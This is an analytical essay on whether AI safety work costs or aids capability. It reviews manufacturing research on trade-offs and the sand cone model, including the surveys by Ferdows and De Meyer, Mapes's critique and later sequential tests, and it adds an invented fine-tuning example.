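# Do safety and capability trade off or accumulate in AI development?

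## Three questions that are often confused

Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether making an AI system safer also makes it less capable. Capability here means how well an AI model performs useful tasks such as mathematics, coding or answering questions. A safety property is a measurable feature that lowers the risk of harm, such as refusing dangerous requests or reasoning in a form that people can read. People who expect a trade-off use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Others expect safety work to make up for at least part of that loss, because people get more use out of a model they can rely on.

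A developer planning a new AI model has limited computing power, a fixed number of engineers and a release date. It has to guess whether safety work will lower the model's test scores, and decide whether to do that work before, after or alongside capability work. Factory managers have long faced a similar decision about quality, delivery, flexibility and cost, which are known as performance dimensions. Manufacturing researchers have argued about it since the 1960s, and much of the argument came from confusing separate claims.

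### Rising together, supporting, coming first

People who say that safety and capability "go together" may mean only that models or companies that score well on one tend to score well on the other. A survey at a single point in time can establish this correlation but cannot explain it.

Mapes (2002), in *Performance Trade-Offs in Manufacturing Plants*, analysed data on 953 British plants that took part in the UK Best Factory Awards between 1993 and 1996. Plants with low unit costs also tended to have consistent quality and fast, reliable delivery, while plants with a larger product range tended to do worse on all of these. Mapes attributed the pattern largely to a common cause. Some plants have steadier processes, less scrap and more punctual suppliers, which help them on every dimension. If this is right, a manager who speeds up delivery another way, such as by paying for faster lorries,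 should not expect unit costs to fall.

A stronger reading of the remark is that improving one thing makes the other easier to improve or keep, a relation called accumulation. Its opposite is a trade-off, in which improving one thing makes the other worse while resources stay fixed. Both are causal claims, so testing them requires changing one thing and observing the other while keeping as much else as possible constant. Researchers have often skipped this step. In a 1986 comparison, Jaikumar found that Japanese manufacturers were both more dependable and more flexible than comparable American ones. The management researchers Ferdows and De Meyer took this to mean that reliable production lets a company run its system more flexibly. Mapes objected that they did not explain why it would, or consider that a third factor might have produced both the dependability and the flexibility.

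One goal can also support another without being supported in return. Stratton, de Leeuw and Sabet, in *Exploring the seminal origins of key operations management developments*, quote a 1986 remark by Wickham Skinner, the Harvard professor who founded the study of manufacturing strategy: "When low cost is the goal quality often gets lost." Skinner added that factories that aimed at quality usually saw their costs fall as well. A survey that reported only a single correlation between quality and low cost would not show this difference. The same could be true of safety and capability in AI, so "does safety help capability?" and "does capability help safety?" need separate answers.

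The sequence claim is that building the same things in a different order gives a different result. In AI development, this means that doing a piece of safety work before a piece of capability work leaves the system in a different state from doing them in the reverse order. A proper test runs both orders from the same starting point with the same resources, changing nothing else. The best-known sequence claim in manufacturing is the sand cone model, in which lasting improvement starts with quality and then adds dependability, speed and cost efficiency.

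Whether improvements accumulate is a separate question from whether their order matters, so quality can lower cost without needing to come first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a quality project saves a factory £2 per unit and a cost-cutting project saves £3. If those savings don't depend on timing, the factory saves £5 per unit in either order. Now suppose the cost-cutting project saves £3 when there are few defects but only £1 when there are many. Doing quality first still saves £5. Doing it second saves only £3 if the cost-cutting project's saving stays at £1 after the defects have gone. If that saving rises to £3 once quality improves, the final total is £5 in either order, though the factory saves less in the meantime by doing quality second. A claim that order changes the final result therefore requires a lasting effect, either because an early step shapes what a later one can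 do or because a later step undoes an earlier one.

The order of safety and capability work can also matter when neither helps the other. For example, if each round of training partly erases the previous one, the model will retain the last round best.

### Skinner's trade-off and the room for improvement

The modern argument started with Skinner's 1969 article on manufacturing as the missing link in corporate strategy. Skinner wrote that a production system "inevitably involves trade-offs and compromises" (quoted in strategy+business). He mainly criticized executives for treating low cost and high efficiency as the whole purpose of a factory and delegating too much manufacturing policy to subordinates. As a result, the compromises their factories made did not fit what customers wanted. In 1974, Skinner proposed a remedy called the focused factory, a plant with one main task.

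In Mapes's reconstruction, the argument for the trade-off is that technology is fixed, resources are finite and several objectives draw on the same resources, so whatever a manager moves towards one objective has to come from another. The conclusion follows almost directly from those premises, so the dispute is over whether they hold in a particular factory at a particular time. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models*, a short guide to the theory, says that improving one dimension must worsen another "unless there is some slack in the system."

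That exception turned out to be very large. A frontier is the set of best combinations a factory can reach with given resources and methods. A factory on the frontier can get more of one thing only by accepting less of another. Slack is the distance from the frontier, and a factory with slack can improve several things at once by making better use of what it already has.

Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On theory in operations management*, built these ideas into a theory of performance frontiers to reconcile trade-offs and accumulation. They separated two limits. The asset frontier depends on buildings and machines, and it moves when a company invests in new plant. The operating frontier depends on how managers run those assets, including schedules, batch sizes, maintenance and staff training. It cannot lie beyond the asset frontier, and a badly run factory falls short even of its own operating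 frontier. Such a factory can improve first by carrying out its existing policies properly, then by adopting better ones. As it approaches its asset frontier, further gains become harder and trade-offs begin to matter.

Both sides of the old argument can then be right about the same firm at different times. Suppose a factory scraps a tenth of its output. In the first year of reform, the staff find out why parts fail and fix the causes, so quality rises and costs fall because less material is wasted. Five years later, there is hardly any scrap left, and making the parts more precise means running the machines more slowly, which raises the cost of every unit. An observer would see accumulation in the first year and a trade-off in the sixth. If the company then buys better machines, quality and cost will both improve again.

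Mapes uses the car group that makes Audi, Volkswagen and Skoda as a real example of how a whole frontier can move while the trade-off remains. At any given time, an Audi costs more to build than a Volkswagen, and a Volkswagen more than a Skoda, because of its higher specification. Yet over the years, electric windows, central locking and air-conditioning spread from Audis to Volkswagens and then to Skodas.

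This makes surveys hard to interpret. In a sample that mixes well-run and badly run factories, the well-run ones will tend to be better at everything, which produces a positive correlation even if every factory on the frontier faces a hard trade-off. Without an estimate of how far each factory is from the frontier, the correlation is little help in understanding the choice facing a manager whose factory has already reached it.

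The theory of frontiers did not end the debate. *Impact pathways* (Wiengarten, Durach and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had by then given up on both the trade-off model and the fixed sequence as universal laws. Wiengarten and colleagues also spoke with executives, mainly at the airline group Lufthansa. Those conversations suggested that strong companies keep shifting their attention between dimensions as circumstances change, and that the best starting point differs by company. They offer this as a first idea that still needs testing.

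### An invented case with two safety methods

An example with made-up numbers shows the difference between slack and a trade-off at the frontier. A team has a model that solves 80% of the problems in a mathematics test. The model answers 30% of harmful requests harmfully. This share is its attack success rate, and lower is safer. The team tries two forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both start from the same model and use 10,000 examples each and about the same computing time.

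| | Mathematics score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80% | 30% |
| Method A: 10,000 examples of refusing harmful requests | 72% | 5% |
| Method B: 5,000 examples of refusing, 5,000 mathematics problems | 80% | 5% |

If the team had stopped after method A, it would have reported that improving safety lowers the mathematics score by eight points. Method B reaches the same level of safety with no loss. The team could have used method B from the start, so the eight-point drop was a shortcoming of method A rather than a necessary tradeoff.

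Finding a better method proves that a loss was avoidable, but failing to find one, however many times, doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the team pushes method B further, until the attack success rate is 1% and the mathematics score has slipped to 77%, and no other known method does better. It is then reasonable to guess that the loss in mathematics is unavoidable at that attack success rate. But this guess is based only on known methods, and somebody may publish a better one next month.

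Method B may still involve a trade-off. The trade-off is defined with resources held fixed, so method B should be compared with the best other use of the same 10,000 examples. If 10,000 mathematics problems and no refusals would have raised the score to 83%, the team has given up three points, even though the model got no worse. Reports of "no loss of capability" usually compare a model with its earlier version, which is an easier test to pass.

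The example provides no evidence that safety supports capability, because the mathematics score did not change under method B. It also can't show whether the sequence matters, because safety training came last in both runs.

### Where in the process the question arises

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything after that. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, reward answers that people prefer, or set it mathematics and coding problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training on such problems produces what the industry calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Fine-tuning can be part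 of post-training, or a customer can do it later. All of these stages adjust the same numbers inside the model, called its weights. A later stage can therefore weaken what the model learned in an earlier one, which is why the sequence claim deserves to be taken seriously for AI.

The answer may depend on the level at which someone asks the question. For one model, we compare the versions before and after a change, as in the invented case. For a training pipeline, the whole chain of training stages, we look at the model at the end, and a loss of safety or capability that appears after one stage may vanish or grow in the next.

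Besides the model, an AI product may include filters that block dangerous requests or answers. These filters don't change the model's weights, so they can't lower the model's own mathematics score. But they can make the product respond more slowly or refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), and testing only the model won't reveal either problem.

Within a company, safety and capability compete for staff, computing power and managers' attention, but they may also share tools, and a reputation for safety may bring in customers whose money pays for both. Skinner's focused factory shows that a trade-off at one level need not hold at another. Each plant faces a trade-off and concentrates on one task, while the company that owns several plants can sell both cheap goods and fine ones. A finding about companies therefore does not transfer to single models, or the other way round.

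### What can carry over from factories

Findings from factories don't establish facts about AI, so the frontier, slack and the possibility of one-way support are hypotheses to test on AI systems. There are specific reasons for caution.

Factories and AI developers measure different things. A factory can count defective parts or late deliveries, although many surveys simply ask managers for a rating. AI researchers count correct answers on a test, or harmful answers to a set of hostile requests, and a different set can give a different result. Even within manufacturing, the answer has depended on the choice of measure. Mapes reports New's argument that modern methods had removed the trade-off between cost and consistent quality, but not the one between cost and a high specification. "Quality" can mean making the same car with fewer faults, which saves money, or making a more luxurious car,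 which does not. "Safety" covers at least as wide a range, so a result about whether a model refuses dangerous requests may not hold for whether its reasoning is readable.

An asset frontier made of buildings and heavy machines moves slowly enough that a researcher can treat it as roughly fixed for a few years, but AI methods change within months. Even a carefully measured trade-off may be slack a year later, because a more efficient method has made it avoidable.

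Unlike manufacturing researchers, AI researchers can test the sequence claim by direct experiment, at least for single models and short pipelines. Manufacturing researchers have relied heavily on surveys because nobody can build the same factory twice and reform it in two different orders. A developer can copy a model, give one copy safety training before capability training and the other copy the reverse, and compare them. Such runs are expensive for large models, and companies cannot be copied at all.

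One observation from manufacturing may apply to AI better than the manufacturing models do. Wiengarten and colleagues think that companies still willingly trade off environmental and social performance because customers can see price, quality and delivery but can rarely check a company's conduct. Users also cannot see many of an AI system's safety properties. If the parallel holds, some AI developers will give up safety for capability even where the frontier does not require it, because few customers would notice.

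## The 1988 survey of European factories

Some manufacturers in the 1980s had better quality than their competitors, delivered more reliably, reacted faster to the market and still had lower costs. Ferdows and De Meyer proposed the sand cone model to explain this in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance* (1990). Both worked at INSEAD, a French business school that regularly surveyed large European manufacturers. They accepted that trade-offs exist, but argued that these depend on how a company pursues an improvement. In their view, cost and quality conflict when managers concentrate on cost, but both improve when managers concentrate on quality.

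### How the cone grows

The sand stands for management effort and resources. A company first pours it on quality. Once that work shows results, the company expands it and starts on dependability, which means a predictable production process and on-time deliveries. It then adds speed, meaning how fast the factory can react to new orders, volumes and products. Ferdows and De Meyer use this speed to gauge flexibility. The company starts programmes aimed directly at cost last, while continuing all the earlier work. In the Institute for Manufacturing's drawing of the cone, each lower layer has to widen before a higher one can rise.

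To show how steep the demand is, Ferdows and De Meyer suggest that a 10% improvement in cost might need improvements of 15% in speed, 25% in dependability and 40% in quality. They made these numbers up as an illustration. The rule applies to every further gain, however good the factory already is. If "40% better quality" means 40% fewer defects, four such rounds would cut costs by about a third and defects by 87%.

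They start with quality because it teaches an organisation useful habits. To find out why parts are faulty, staff have to pay attention to detail, learn how the process works and try out changes. Work on dependability then exposes gaps in what the company knows about its own process, and work on speed produces more ideas for improvement. By then most of the effort already goes into the things that drive costs, so a cost programme can succeed without damaging anything else. Starting with cost would build fewer of these habits.

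The survey did not measure the habits, though, and they are the same kind of common cause that Mapes proposed for British plants. If the habits are what matters, a company that acquired them another way might not need to start with quality.

### Nakane's earlier sequence

Jinichiro Nakane of Waseda University in Tokyo, who ran a similar survey in Japan, had proposed a sequence in 1986 that also began with quality and dependability but put cost third and flexibility last. Nakane thought of the stages as minimum levels. A company that tried to become flexible before reaching the minimum on the other three would, in Nakane's words, "get a chaos condition and end tragically."

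Ferdows and De Meyer swapped the last two stages and replaced the minimum levels with continuous growth. Under Nakane's rule, a company with good enough quality can turn its attention elsewhere, but in the sand cone it has to keep improving quality faster than everything above it. Ferdows and De Meyer say the changes came from their own research, but they don't test one order against the other in their article.

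The evidence for Nakane's version came from managers' stated priorities. *Flexibility* (De Meyer, Nakane and colleagues, 1989) compared the 1986 answers of 214 Japanese, 186 North American and 174 European manufacturers. The North Americans and Europeans ranked consistent quality first and flexibility near the bottom. The Japanese ranked low prices first, rapid design changes second and consistent quality third. De Meyer and colleagues concluded that the Japanese had already secured quality and dependability and were moving on to making varied products cheaply, while the others were still catching up.

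On this reading, European managers ranked quality high because their factories were weak on it, and Japanese managers ranked it lower because theirs were already strong. The next European survey gave some reason to doubt this explanation for Europe. *European manufacturers* (Ferdows and De Meyer, 1988) reports that managers again ranked consistent quality as most important. But when asked how far their factories fell short of the level they wanted, they reported one of the smallest gaps for quality and the largest for low prices and rapid design changes. Being behind on quality therefore doesn't seem to be why they ranked it first, at least by their own assessment.

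The same article, written in October 1987, already called improvements in manufacturing "in some respects cumulative". The two researchers then used the 1988 survey to test and illustrate this idea.

### What the managers reported

The researchers mailed 850 questionnaires in 1988 and received 187 replies from 14 countries, 167 of which included answers on performance. Only a fifth of the replies described a single plant. The rest covered a division, a group of businesses or a whole company. The typical respondent was large, profitable and growing, with a bigger market share than its main competitor. Ferdows and De Meyer acknowledge that the sample does not represent European industry as a whole.

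Managers estimated the level of eight indicators at the end of 1987, with 1985 set at 100. A score of 109 for quality meant the manager thought quality had improved by 9%. Nobody checked these estimates against factory records. Managers also marked which of 39 improvement programmes, from quality circles to plant closures, they had greatly emphasised in the previous year.

Four of the indicators represented the four dimensions: making products to specification for quality, on-time delivery for dependability, the speed of developing new products for flexibility, and unit production cost for cost.

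### How many things improved at once

Ferdows and De Meyer reasoned that if trade-off theory were right, more companies would improve only one of these four indicators than two, more would improve two than three, and so on. In fact, 62% improved more than one, and the largest group improved exactly two. Ferdows and De Meyer concluded that the theory needed at least some revision.

The theory probably doesn't make this prediction. Mapes objects that it allows simultaneous improvements, and implies instead that companies which do unusually well on one measure will tend to do unusually badly on another. The count also leaves out losses. The 62% includes any company that improved quality and delivery while its costs and development times got worse, which is a clear trade-off. Only the companies that improved on all four measures, 4% of the sample, certainly got worse on none of them.

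Companies may also have made sacrifices that the four indicators did not cover. Ferdows and De Meyer thought this unlikely because their respondents were growing and profitable. But some companies may have given up product variety for quality. Those with large quality gains had put more emphasis on narrowing their product lines than those with none. Product variety was not among the eight indicators, so the results would not show its loss.

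Mapes estimated how many companies would have improved on more than one indicator if the four indicators were unrelated. The article does not say how many companies improved on each one, so Mapes estimated this from the averages and spread of the answers, assuming a bell curve. On that basis, 85% of companies should have improved on more than one indicator. The real figure was only 62%, so Mapes concluded that the data showed trade-offs after all.

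This argument is also flawed, because a link between the indicators changes how improvements are spread among companies but not the average number per company. Mapes's estimates imply an average of 2.5 improvements, while the companies reported about 1.8. The bell-curve estimates of how many companies improved on each indicator must therefore be too high, perhaps because many managers answered 100 for "no change". About 1.8 improvements out of four means that, on average, each indicator improved in roughly 46% of companies. The last column of the table shows what chance alone would produce at that rate.

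| Indicators improved | Companies in the survey | Mapes's estimate if unrelated | Unrelated, with a 46% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| One | 25% | 13% | 29% |
| Two | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| Three | 18% | 37% | 21% |
| Four | 4% | 15% | 4% |

(The survey figures, which Mapes took from a chart, add up to 96%.)

The survey results are close to the last column. If the four kinds of improvement were unrelated and each had a slightly less than even chance of happening, about 62% of companies would also achieve more than one. The count is therefore not evidence for either trade-offs or accumulation.

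Gains in quality, on-time delivery and development speed tended to go together, though weakly, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Unit cost had no statistically significant link with any of the three, and its correlation with quality was 0.04. This doesn't fit well with a model in which lower costs build on quality, but it doesn't settle whether companies on the frontier face trade-offs. *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2010) distinguishes trade-offs that show up as a negative correlation from those that appear only after a company has improved several things together.

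### The assumption of no slack

The count could challenge trade-off theory only if the companies had no slack. Ferdows and De Meyer did not measure slack but assumed that most of their respondents had none in 1985, because the sample leaned towards large and successful companies.

Their other surveys make this hard to believe. A third of the manufacturers in the sample had reported a loss in the early 1980s, and the article on the 1987 survey describes the typical respondent as a company that believed it had restructured and was closing the gap in quality. A company still recovering in 1985 probably had plenty of waste left to remove. High profits would not prove otherwise, since a company can earn them from a strong brand or a weak competitor.

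They also treated working at "industry standards" as being close to the frontier. But their article starts from manufacturers that beat their competitors on every dimension. If those manufacturers used about the same resources as their competitors, a company that only met industry standards was some way behind the frontier.

### The zero-defect programmes

The other main test concerned the improvement programmes. If quality is the base of the cone, quality programmes should be associated with gains on the most indicators, dependability programmes with gains on the next most, and cost programmes with gains in cost alone. For each of the eight indicators, Ferdows and De Meyer compared companies with above-average gains to companies with no gain, leaving out those in between. They then looked for programmes that one group had emphasised significantly more than the other.

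Companies with large gains in quality, on-time delivery, development speed or inventory turnover (how quickly a company uses up and replaces its stock) had put more emphasis on zero-defect programmes, which aim to eliminate faulty output rather than keep it at an acceptable level. This was not the case for gains in unit cost or overhead cost. Two other quality programmes each went with gains on two indicators. Statistical control of the production process went with better quality and unit costs, and work on suppliers' quality went with better quality and faster development.

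These results fit the base of the model better than its upper layers. Value analysis, a method of redesigning products that companies commonly use to save money, ranked second and was associated with improvements in quality, development speed and overhead costs. Ferdows and De Meyer call their evidence for the layers above quality "scant", partly because the questionnaire was not designed to test the model and many programmes served several purposes.

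Some of the associations are probably accidental. Comparing 39 programmes on eight indicators takes 312 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 16 would look significant by chance, compared with the roughly 40 that the article lists. The four zero-defect results are also not independent. Because gains on several of these indicators went together, the same successful companies would appear in the better group repeatedly, and any programme they favoured would seem to have wide effects.

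The direction of cause is also uncertain. Ferdows and De Meyer acknowledge that their method can strictly show only association, but think it reasonable to assume that the programmes were at least partly responsible for the gains. They had been more cautious a year earlier, when the 1987 survey found that more profitable companies had put more emphasis on worker safety and other programmes for employees. They said then that they could not tell whether the programmes raised profits or good times made companies more attentive to their staff. Worker safety was also among the 39 programmes in 1988, but it did not separate the better group from the worse on any of the eight indicators. Some gains may also have come before the programmes that supposedly caused them, because managers named the programmes they had emphasised in the previous year, while the gains covered 1985 to 1987.

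The questionnaire also did not record the order in which a company started its programmes, so even a proven effect of zero-defect programmes would not show that quality has to come first.

### Cost and delivery improved more often than quality

Ferdows and De Meyer also looked at the 102 companies that had improved at least two of the four main indicators. If these companies were following the order in the cone model, quality should have improved most often, followed by delivery, speed and cost. Instead, cost and delivery had both improved more often than quality.

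They offer two interpretations. If the companies were removing slack and catching up with global standards, the model did not yet apply to them. If they were already at their industry's standard, many of their gains might not rest on deep and lasting improvements. Neither interpretation counts against the model. The first also undermines the case against trade-off theory, because that case depended on the same companies having no slack. Mapes adds that the model changes here from a description of what excellent manufacturers do to advice about what companies should do.

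One survey result does favour the model, although the article does not mention it. The average gain was 9% in quality, 8% in on-time delivery, 6% in development speed and zero in unit cost, which is the order of the sand cone. Costs could improve at more companies than quality did and still show no average gain if many companies made small savings and others saw large increases. The differences among the first three averages are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between them and cost is too large for that. Still, these averages do not show that the companies that improved quality were the ones that cut costs, and the correlation of 0.04 suggests that they mostly were not.

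### Time lags

Companies with better quality and delivery had emphasised programmes that gave workers more responsibility for planning, but so had companies whose unit costs had failed to improve. Ferdows and De Meyer suggest that the cost savings may not have arrived yet, because the sand cone takes time to build and the benefits reach its lower layers first.

They explain another odd result in a similar way. Programmes that linked information systems across departments were more common among companies with no gains in delivery speed or inventory turnover. They mention poor project management and the limits of questionnaires as possible causes, then suggest that these companies had gained some flexibility and now had to wait for cost efficiency to improve.

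Such delays are plausible. *Influence of manufacturing improvement programmes on performance* (De Meyer and Ferdows, 1990), a companion article that used the same series of surveys, reports that some programmes do harm in the short term but can help later. But the sand cone article never specifies how long the delay should be. The link between statistical process control and better costs counted as support for the model, yet the model could also explain the link between worker planning and worse costs. If researchers can add a delay after seeing the results, they can reconcile almost any theory of gradual improvement with the data. To test the explanation, they would have to specify the delay in advance, for example by predicting that the companies which gave workers more planning responsibility would have lower unit costs by 1990, and then go back to those companies.

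INSEAD continued its surveys, and *Manufacturing Operations in Europe* (De Meyer, 1998) reviews the decade from 1986 to 1996. Quality had become less of a priority and dependable delivery more of one, and De Meyer expected price and quick changes in volume to be the next objectives. This order resembles both the sand cone and Nakane's sequence, but it does not favour either because price and flexibility rose together. These were also, again, priorities and not results, and De Meyer links the growing emphasis on price to events outside the factory, such as the opening of Eastern European markets.

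### What could have counted against the model

Ferdows and De Meyer say they have not proved their model and offer it as a proposition for further research. That research can be useful only if some possible result would count against the model.

The existing survey answers could have been used to test one prediction. Each of the four indicators either improved or did not, so there were 16 possible combinations. A company building the cone in strict order should show one of only five: no improvement, quality alone, quality and delivery, those two plus speed, or all four. If each indicator improved in 46% of companies, independently of the others, about 32% of companies would fit one of the five by chance. A share well above 32% would have been evidence that companies follow the sequence, and a share near or below it would have been evidence against this. Later researchers made counts of this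 kind.

But a low share would not refute the model as advice, because Ferdows and De Meyer expected few companies to follow it exactly. The advice depends on the word "lasting". When a company without slack cuts its costs while quality gets worse, the model implies that the saving came from something temporary, such as exchange rates, outsourcing or postponed investment. Testing this would require following companies for years after they cut their costs, which a single survey covering two years could not do. The model would be wrong if companies that cut costs first kept their savings as long as those that improved quality first, without getting worse in other areas.

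## Counting the factories that fit a sequence

If quality has to come first, few factories should be good at delivery, flexibility or cost while their quality is poor. Researchers can check this with a single survey, without following factories over time. *The cumulative capability sand cone model revisited* (Schroeder, Shah and Peng, 2011) did so for plants in Finland, Germany, Japan, Korea, Sweden and the United States, using a method now known as the sequential test. Other researchers have since repeated the test elsewhere.

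### Five patterns out of sixteen

The test uses quality, delivery, flexibility and cost, which are later researchers' names for the four layers of the sand cone. For each dimension, the researchers label a plant high if it scores above the median and low if it scores below. This gives 16 possible patterns, like the 16 combinations of improvements in the 1988 survey.

A plant fits an order if it is never high on a later dimension while low on an earlier one. As in that survey, five patterns fit the sand cone, from low on everything to high on everything. A plant with low costs but poor quality does not fit.

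Boon-itt and Wong (2016), in *Empirical investigation of alternate cumulative capability models*, ran the test on Thai manufacturers and reported that 52% of plants fitted the sand cone, compared with 47% in the study by Schroeder and colleagues and 49% in a 2013 study by Narasimhan and Schoenherr. Vilkas, Duobiene and Rauleckas (2020), in *The cumulative capability models*, instead give 53% for the Schroeder study, and 53% and 49% for two samples in the 2013 study. The two figures for the Schroeder study, 47% and 53%, add up to 100%, so one of the two teams may have quoted the share of plants that did not fit, but about half of the plants fitted either way.

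Half is less striking than it sounds for one order out of 24, because the orders overlap heavily. Each one accepts five of the 16 patterns, so if the four dimensions were unrelated, 31% of plants would fit any given order by chance, about the same share as in the 1988 survey.

Positive correlations between the dimensions raise this figure further, because more plants then score high on all four or low on all four, and those plants fit all 24 orders. If the scores moved together perfectly, every plant would fit every order.

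One case in between has an exact answer. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, a plant is equally likely to be high on none, one, two, three or all four dimensions, so each group contains 20% of the plants. Every plant in the first and last groups fits the sand cone. So do one in four of the plants high on exactly one dimension (those high on quality), one in six of those high on two (those with the right pair), and one in four of those high on three (those with the right three). The total is 20 + 5 + 3.3 + 5 + 20, or about 53%.

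No dimension in this example supports another or comes before it, yet the share is as high as any the researchers reported. With a correlation of 0.37, the average in the Thai survey, the expected share is about 47%. Correlations were stronger in the plants that Schroeder and colleagues studied. Vilkas and colleagues quote correlations between 0.61 and 0.70 for neighbouring dimensions in the sand cone. So a share of about half is roughly what one would expect without any sequence.

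### The Thai plants

Boon-itt and Wong sent a questionnaire to 1,708 people at car, electronics and food manufacturers and received 368 usable replies. They wanted to compare the sand cone with Nakane's older order, which puts cost third and flexibility last. They published the number of plants with each of the 16 patterns, so readers can repeat the test for every possible order.

The published numbers add up to only 348 of the 368 plants, and the article does not account for the other 20. Respondents could answer "not applicable", which may be why. The 182 plants that fit the sand cone are 52% of the 348, but 49% of the full sample. The 180 plants that fit Nakane's order, which Boon-itt and Wong give as 51%, are also 49% of the full sample.

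The two orders share their first two steps, so 162 plants fit both. Only plants that are high on quality, delivery and exactly one other dimension fit one order but not the other. Of these, 20 were high on flexibility and 18 on cost. Boon-itt and Wong accept that the test cannot choose between the two orders, but they say it narrows the possibilities to these two. The results for the full set of orders do not support this.

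| Order | Plants that fit | Share of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, quality, flexibility, cost (the best fit) | 198 | 56.9% |
| Quality, delivery, flexibility, cost (sand cone) | 182 | 52.3% |
| Cost, flexibility, delivery, quality (sand cone reversed) | 181 | 52.0% |
| Quality, delivery, cost, flexibility (Nakane) | 180 | 51.7% |
| Average of all 24 orders | 177 | 50.7% |
| Quality, cost, flexibility, delivery (the worst fit) | 153 | 44.0% |

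The sand cone ranks sixth out of 24 orders by number of plants, with one more plant than its exact reverse. Boon-itt and Wong list four orders as having the most plants, but all four start with quality, and one of them has the fewest plants of any order.

Most of the plants that fit the sand cone are the 128 that are high on everything or low on everything, and these would fit any order. Of the remaining 220 plants, 54 fit the sand cone, compared with about 49 for an average order.

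Plants with a single strength are a more direct check on the base of the cone. Of the 88 such plants, only 11 were high on quality. The other 77 were high on delivery (27), cost (26) or flexibility (24). Plants that master quality might soon master something else, which would explain why so few had quality alone, but not why 77 had another strength without it.

### What a pattern leaves out

Even if the share of plants that fit the sequence were far above chance, it would not show the order in which they built their capabilities. A plant with good quality and delivery but poor flexibility and high costs may have built quality first, delivery first or both together. It may also have had low costs in the past.

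The labels are also relative. "High" means above the sample median, so half the plants count as low on quality even if they all make excellent products. The sand cone model is about how far a factory has improved its own quality before it moves on, which the median split does not measure.

The test also counts how many factories fit a sequence without measuring whether that sequence served them well. If most factories began by cutting costs and their managers later regretted it, the test would still favour a sequence that starts with cost.

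Narasimhan and Schoenherr tried to approximate a study of change over time with a repeated cross-section, which surveys a population twice but not necessarily the same plants. According to Boon-itt and Wong, the surveys covered Hungary, Italy and Taiwan, and manufacturers did not follow the sand cone as they progressed.

A repeated cross-section can show that average quality rose between two dates, which a single survey cannot. But the rise may come from weak plants closing or from different plants answering the second survey. Averages can also show a sequence that no plant went through. Suppose half the plants improve only their quality in the first five years, and the other half improve only their delivery in the next five. Average quality rises first and average delivery second, although no plant has improved both.

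### Arrows between the dimensions

The other common method, path analysis, uses the scores themselves instead of high and low labels. A researcher draws arrows between the dimensions, for example from quality to delivery, and estimates a coefficient for each arrow. A coefficient of 0.5 means that plants one standard deviation better on quality are, on average, half a standard deviation better on delivery, after adjusting for any other dimensions with arrows to delivery. A structural equation model does the same but treats each dimension as something that several questions measure imperfectly. Boon-itt and Wong used 17 questions for their four dimensions.

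Each arrangement of arrows implies a set of correlations, and the researcher checks how closely they match the data. In a simple chain, the implied correlation between the two ends is the product of the coefficients along the way. For Nakane's order, Boon-itt and Wong estimated coefficients of 0.57 from quality to delivery, 0.27 from delivery to cost and 0.41 from cost to flexibility. The product is 0.06, but the plants' scores for quality and flexibility had a correlation of 0.35. A chain in which each dimension affects only the next therefore leaves most of the correlation between quality and flexibility unexplained.

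To choose between the two orders, Boon-itt and Wong compared measures of fit. One is chi-square, which grows with the mismatch between the model and the data. Another, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty of two points for each adjustable quantity in the model. Lower is better on both. They preferred Nakane's order because it had a chi-square of 183, against 232 for the sand cone, and an Akaike score of 303, against 344.

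This comparison was uneven. Both chains have three arrows and use the same 17 questions, so their models should have the same number of adjustable quantities. But Boon-itt and Wong report 110 and 114 degrees of freedom, which means the model for Nakane's order had four more adjustable quantities, and they do not say what these were. The better fit may have come from these extra quantities rather than the order, and the Akaike penalty of eight points does not rule this out.

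Boon-itt and Wong then added three arrows to each chain, so that quality and delivery could affect every later dimension directly. Fit improved for both orders, and the gap in chi-square shrank from 49 to less than one (160.04 against 160.97). This is to be expected, because once an arrow connects every pair of dimensions, reversing the one between cost and flexibility does not change the correlations that the model can produce. Boon-itt and Wong still chose the version with cost third as the best representation of the "true model".

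The same difficulty affects simple chains. The product of the coefficients 0.57, 0.27 and 0.41 is the same in either direction, so a chain that starts with flexibility and ends with quality fits exactly as well as Nakane's order. A good fit in a single survey therefore cannot show whether quality comes first or last. The researcher has to choose the direction on other grounds and can use the data only to estimate the size of the coefficients.

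This also affects how to interpret a large "effect" in such a model. Boon-itt and Wong report a total effect of quality on cost of 0.29 and conclude that heavy early investment in quality and delivery can speed up progress on the rest. But 0.29 is also the simple correlation between the two scores. Because nothing comes before quality in the model, the whole correlation counts as quality's effect.

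Poor fit is more informative because it can be evidence against a model. For example, the simple chains left out the direct link between quality and flexibility, and the data were inconsistent with leaving it out. So it is reasonable to reject a strict chain for these Thai plants, but we can't tell from the survey which step came first.

### Different orders in different samples

Rosenzweig and Roth (2004), in *Towards a theory of competitive progression*, fitted a path model to data from high-tech manufacturers and concluded that, on average, these firms acquired quality, reliable delivery, flexible volumes and low cost in the order of the sand cone. Like Ferdows and De Meyer, they explain the order by what staff learn at each step, and add that each step removes wasted activity and so raises profits. The path model is consistent with this explanation, but also with one in which experienced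 staff improve everything at once.

Bortolotti, Danese and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging fitness and lean bundles to build the cumulative performance sand cone model*, also found support for the sand cone across 317 plants in ten countries, and preferred it to the alternative models they tested. But they placed a general "fitness" beneath quality, made up of staff management, equipment maintenance, a clear manufacturing strategy and close relations with suppliers. If fitness comes first, good quality may partly be an early sign of a well-run plant rather than the source of its other strengths.

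Corbett and Clay Whybark (2001), in *Searching for the sandcone in the GMRG data*, found that firms using more manufacturing practices tended to perform better, but some got much better results than others from a similar number. The researchers compared the firms with unusually good results to those with unusually poor ones and found "some evidence" of a sand cone effect.

The evidence from developing countries fits accumulation better than it fits the sand cone's order. Amoako-Gyampah and Meredith (2007), in *Examining cumulative capabilities in a developing economy*, studied 126 manufacturers in Ghana and found no trade-offs among the four dimensions, but cost came second, after quality. They attribute this to Ghana's very different economic conditions.

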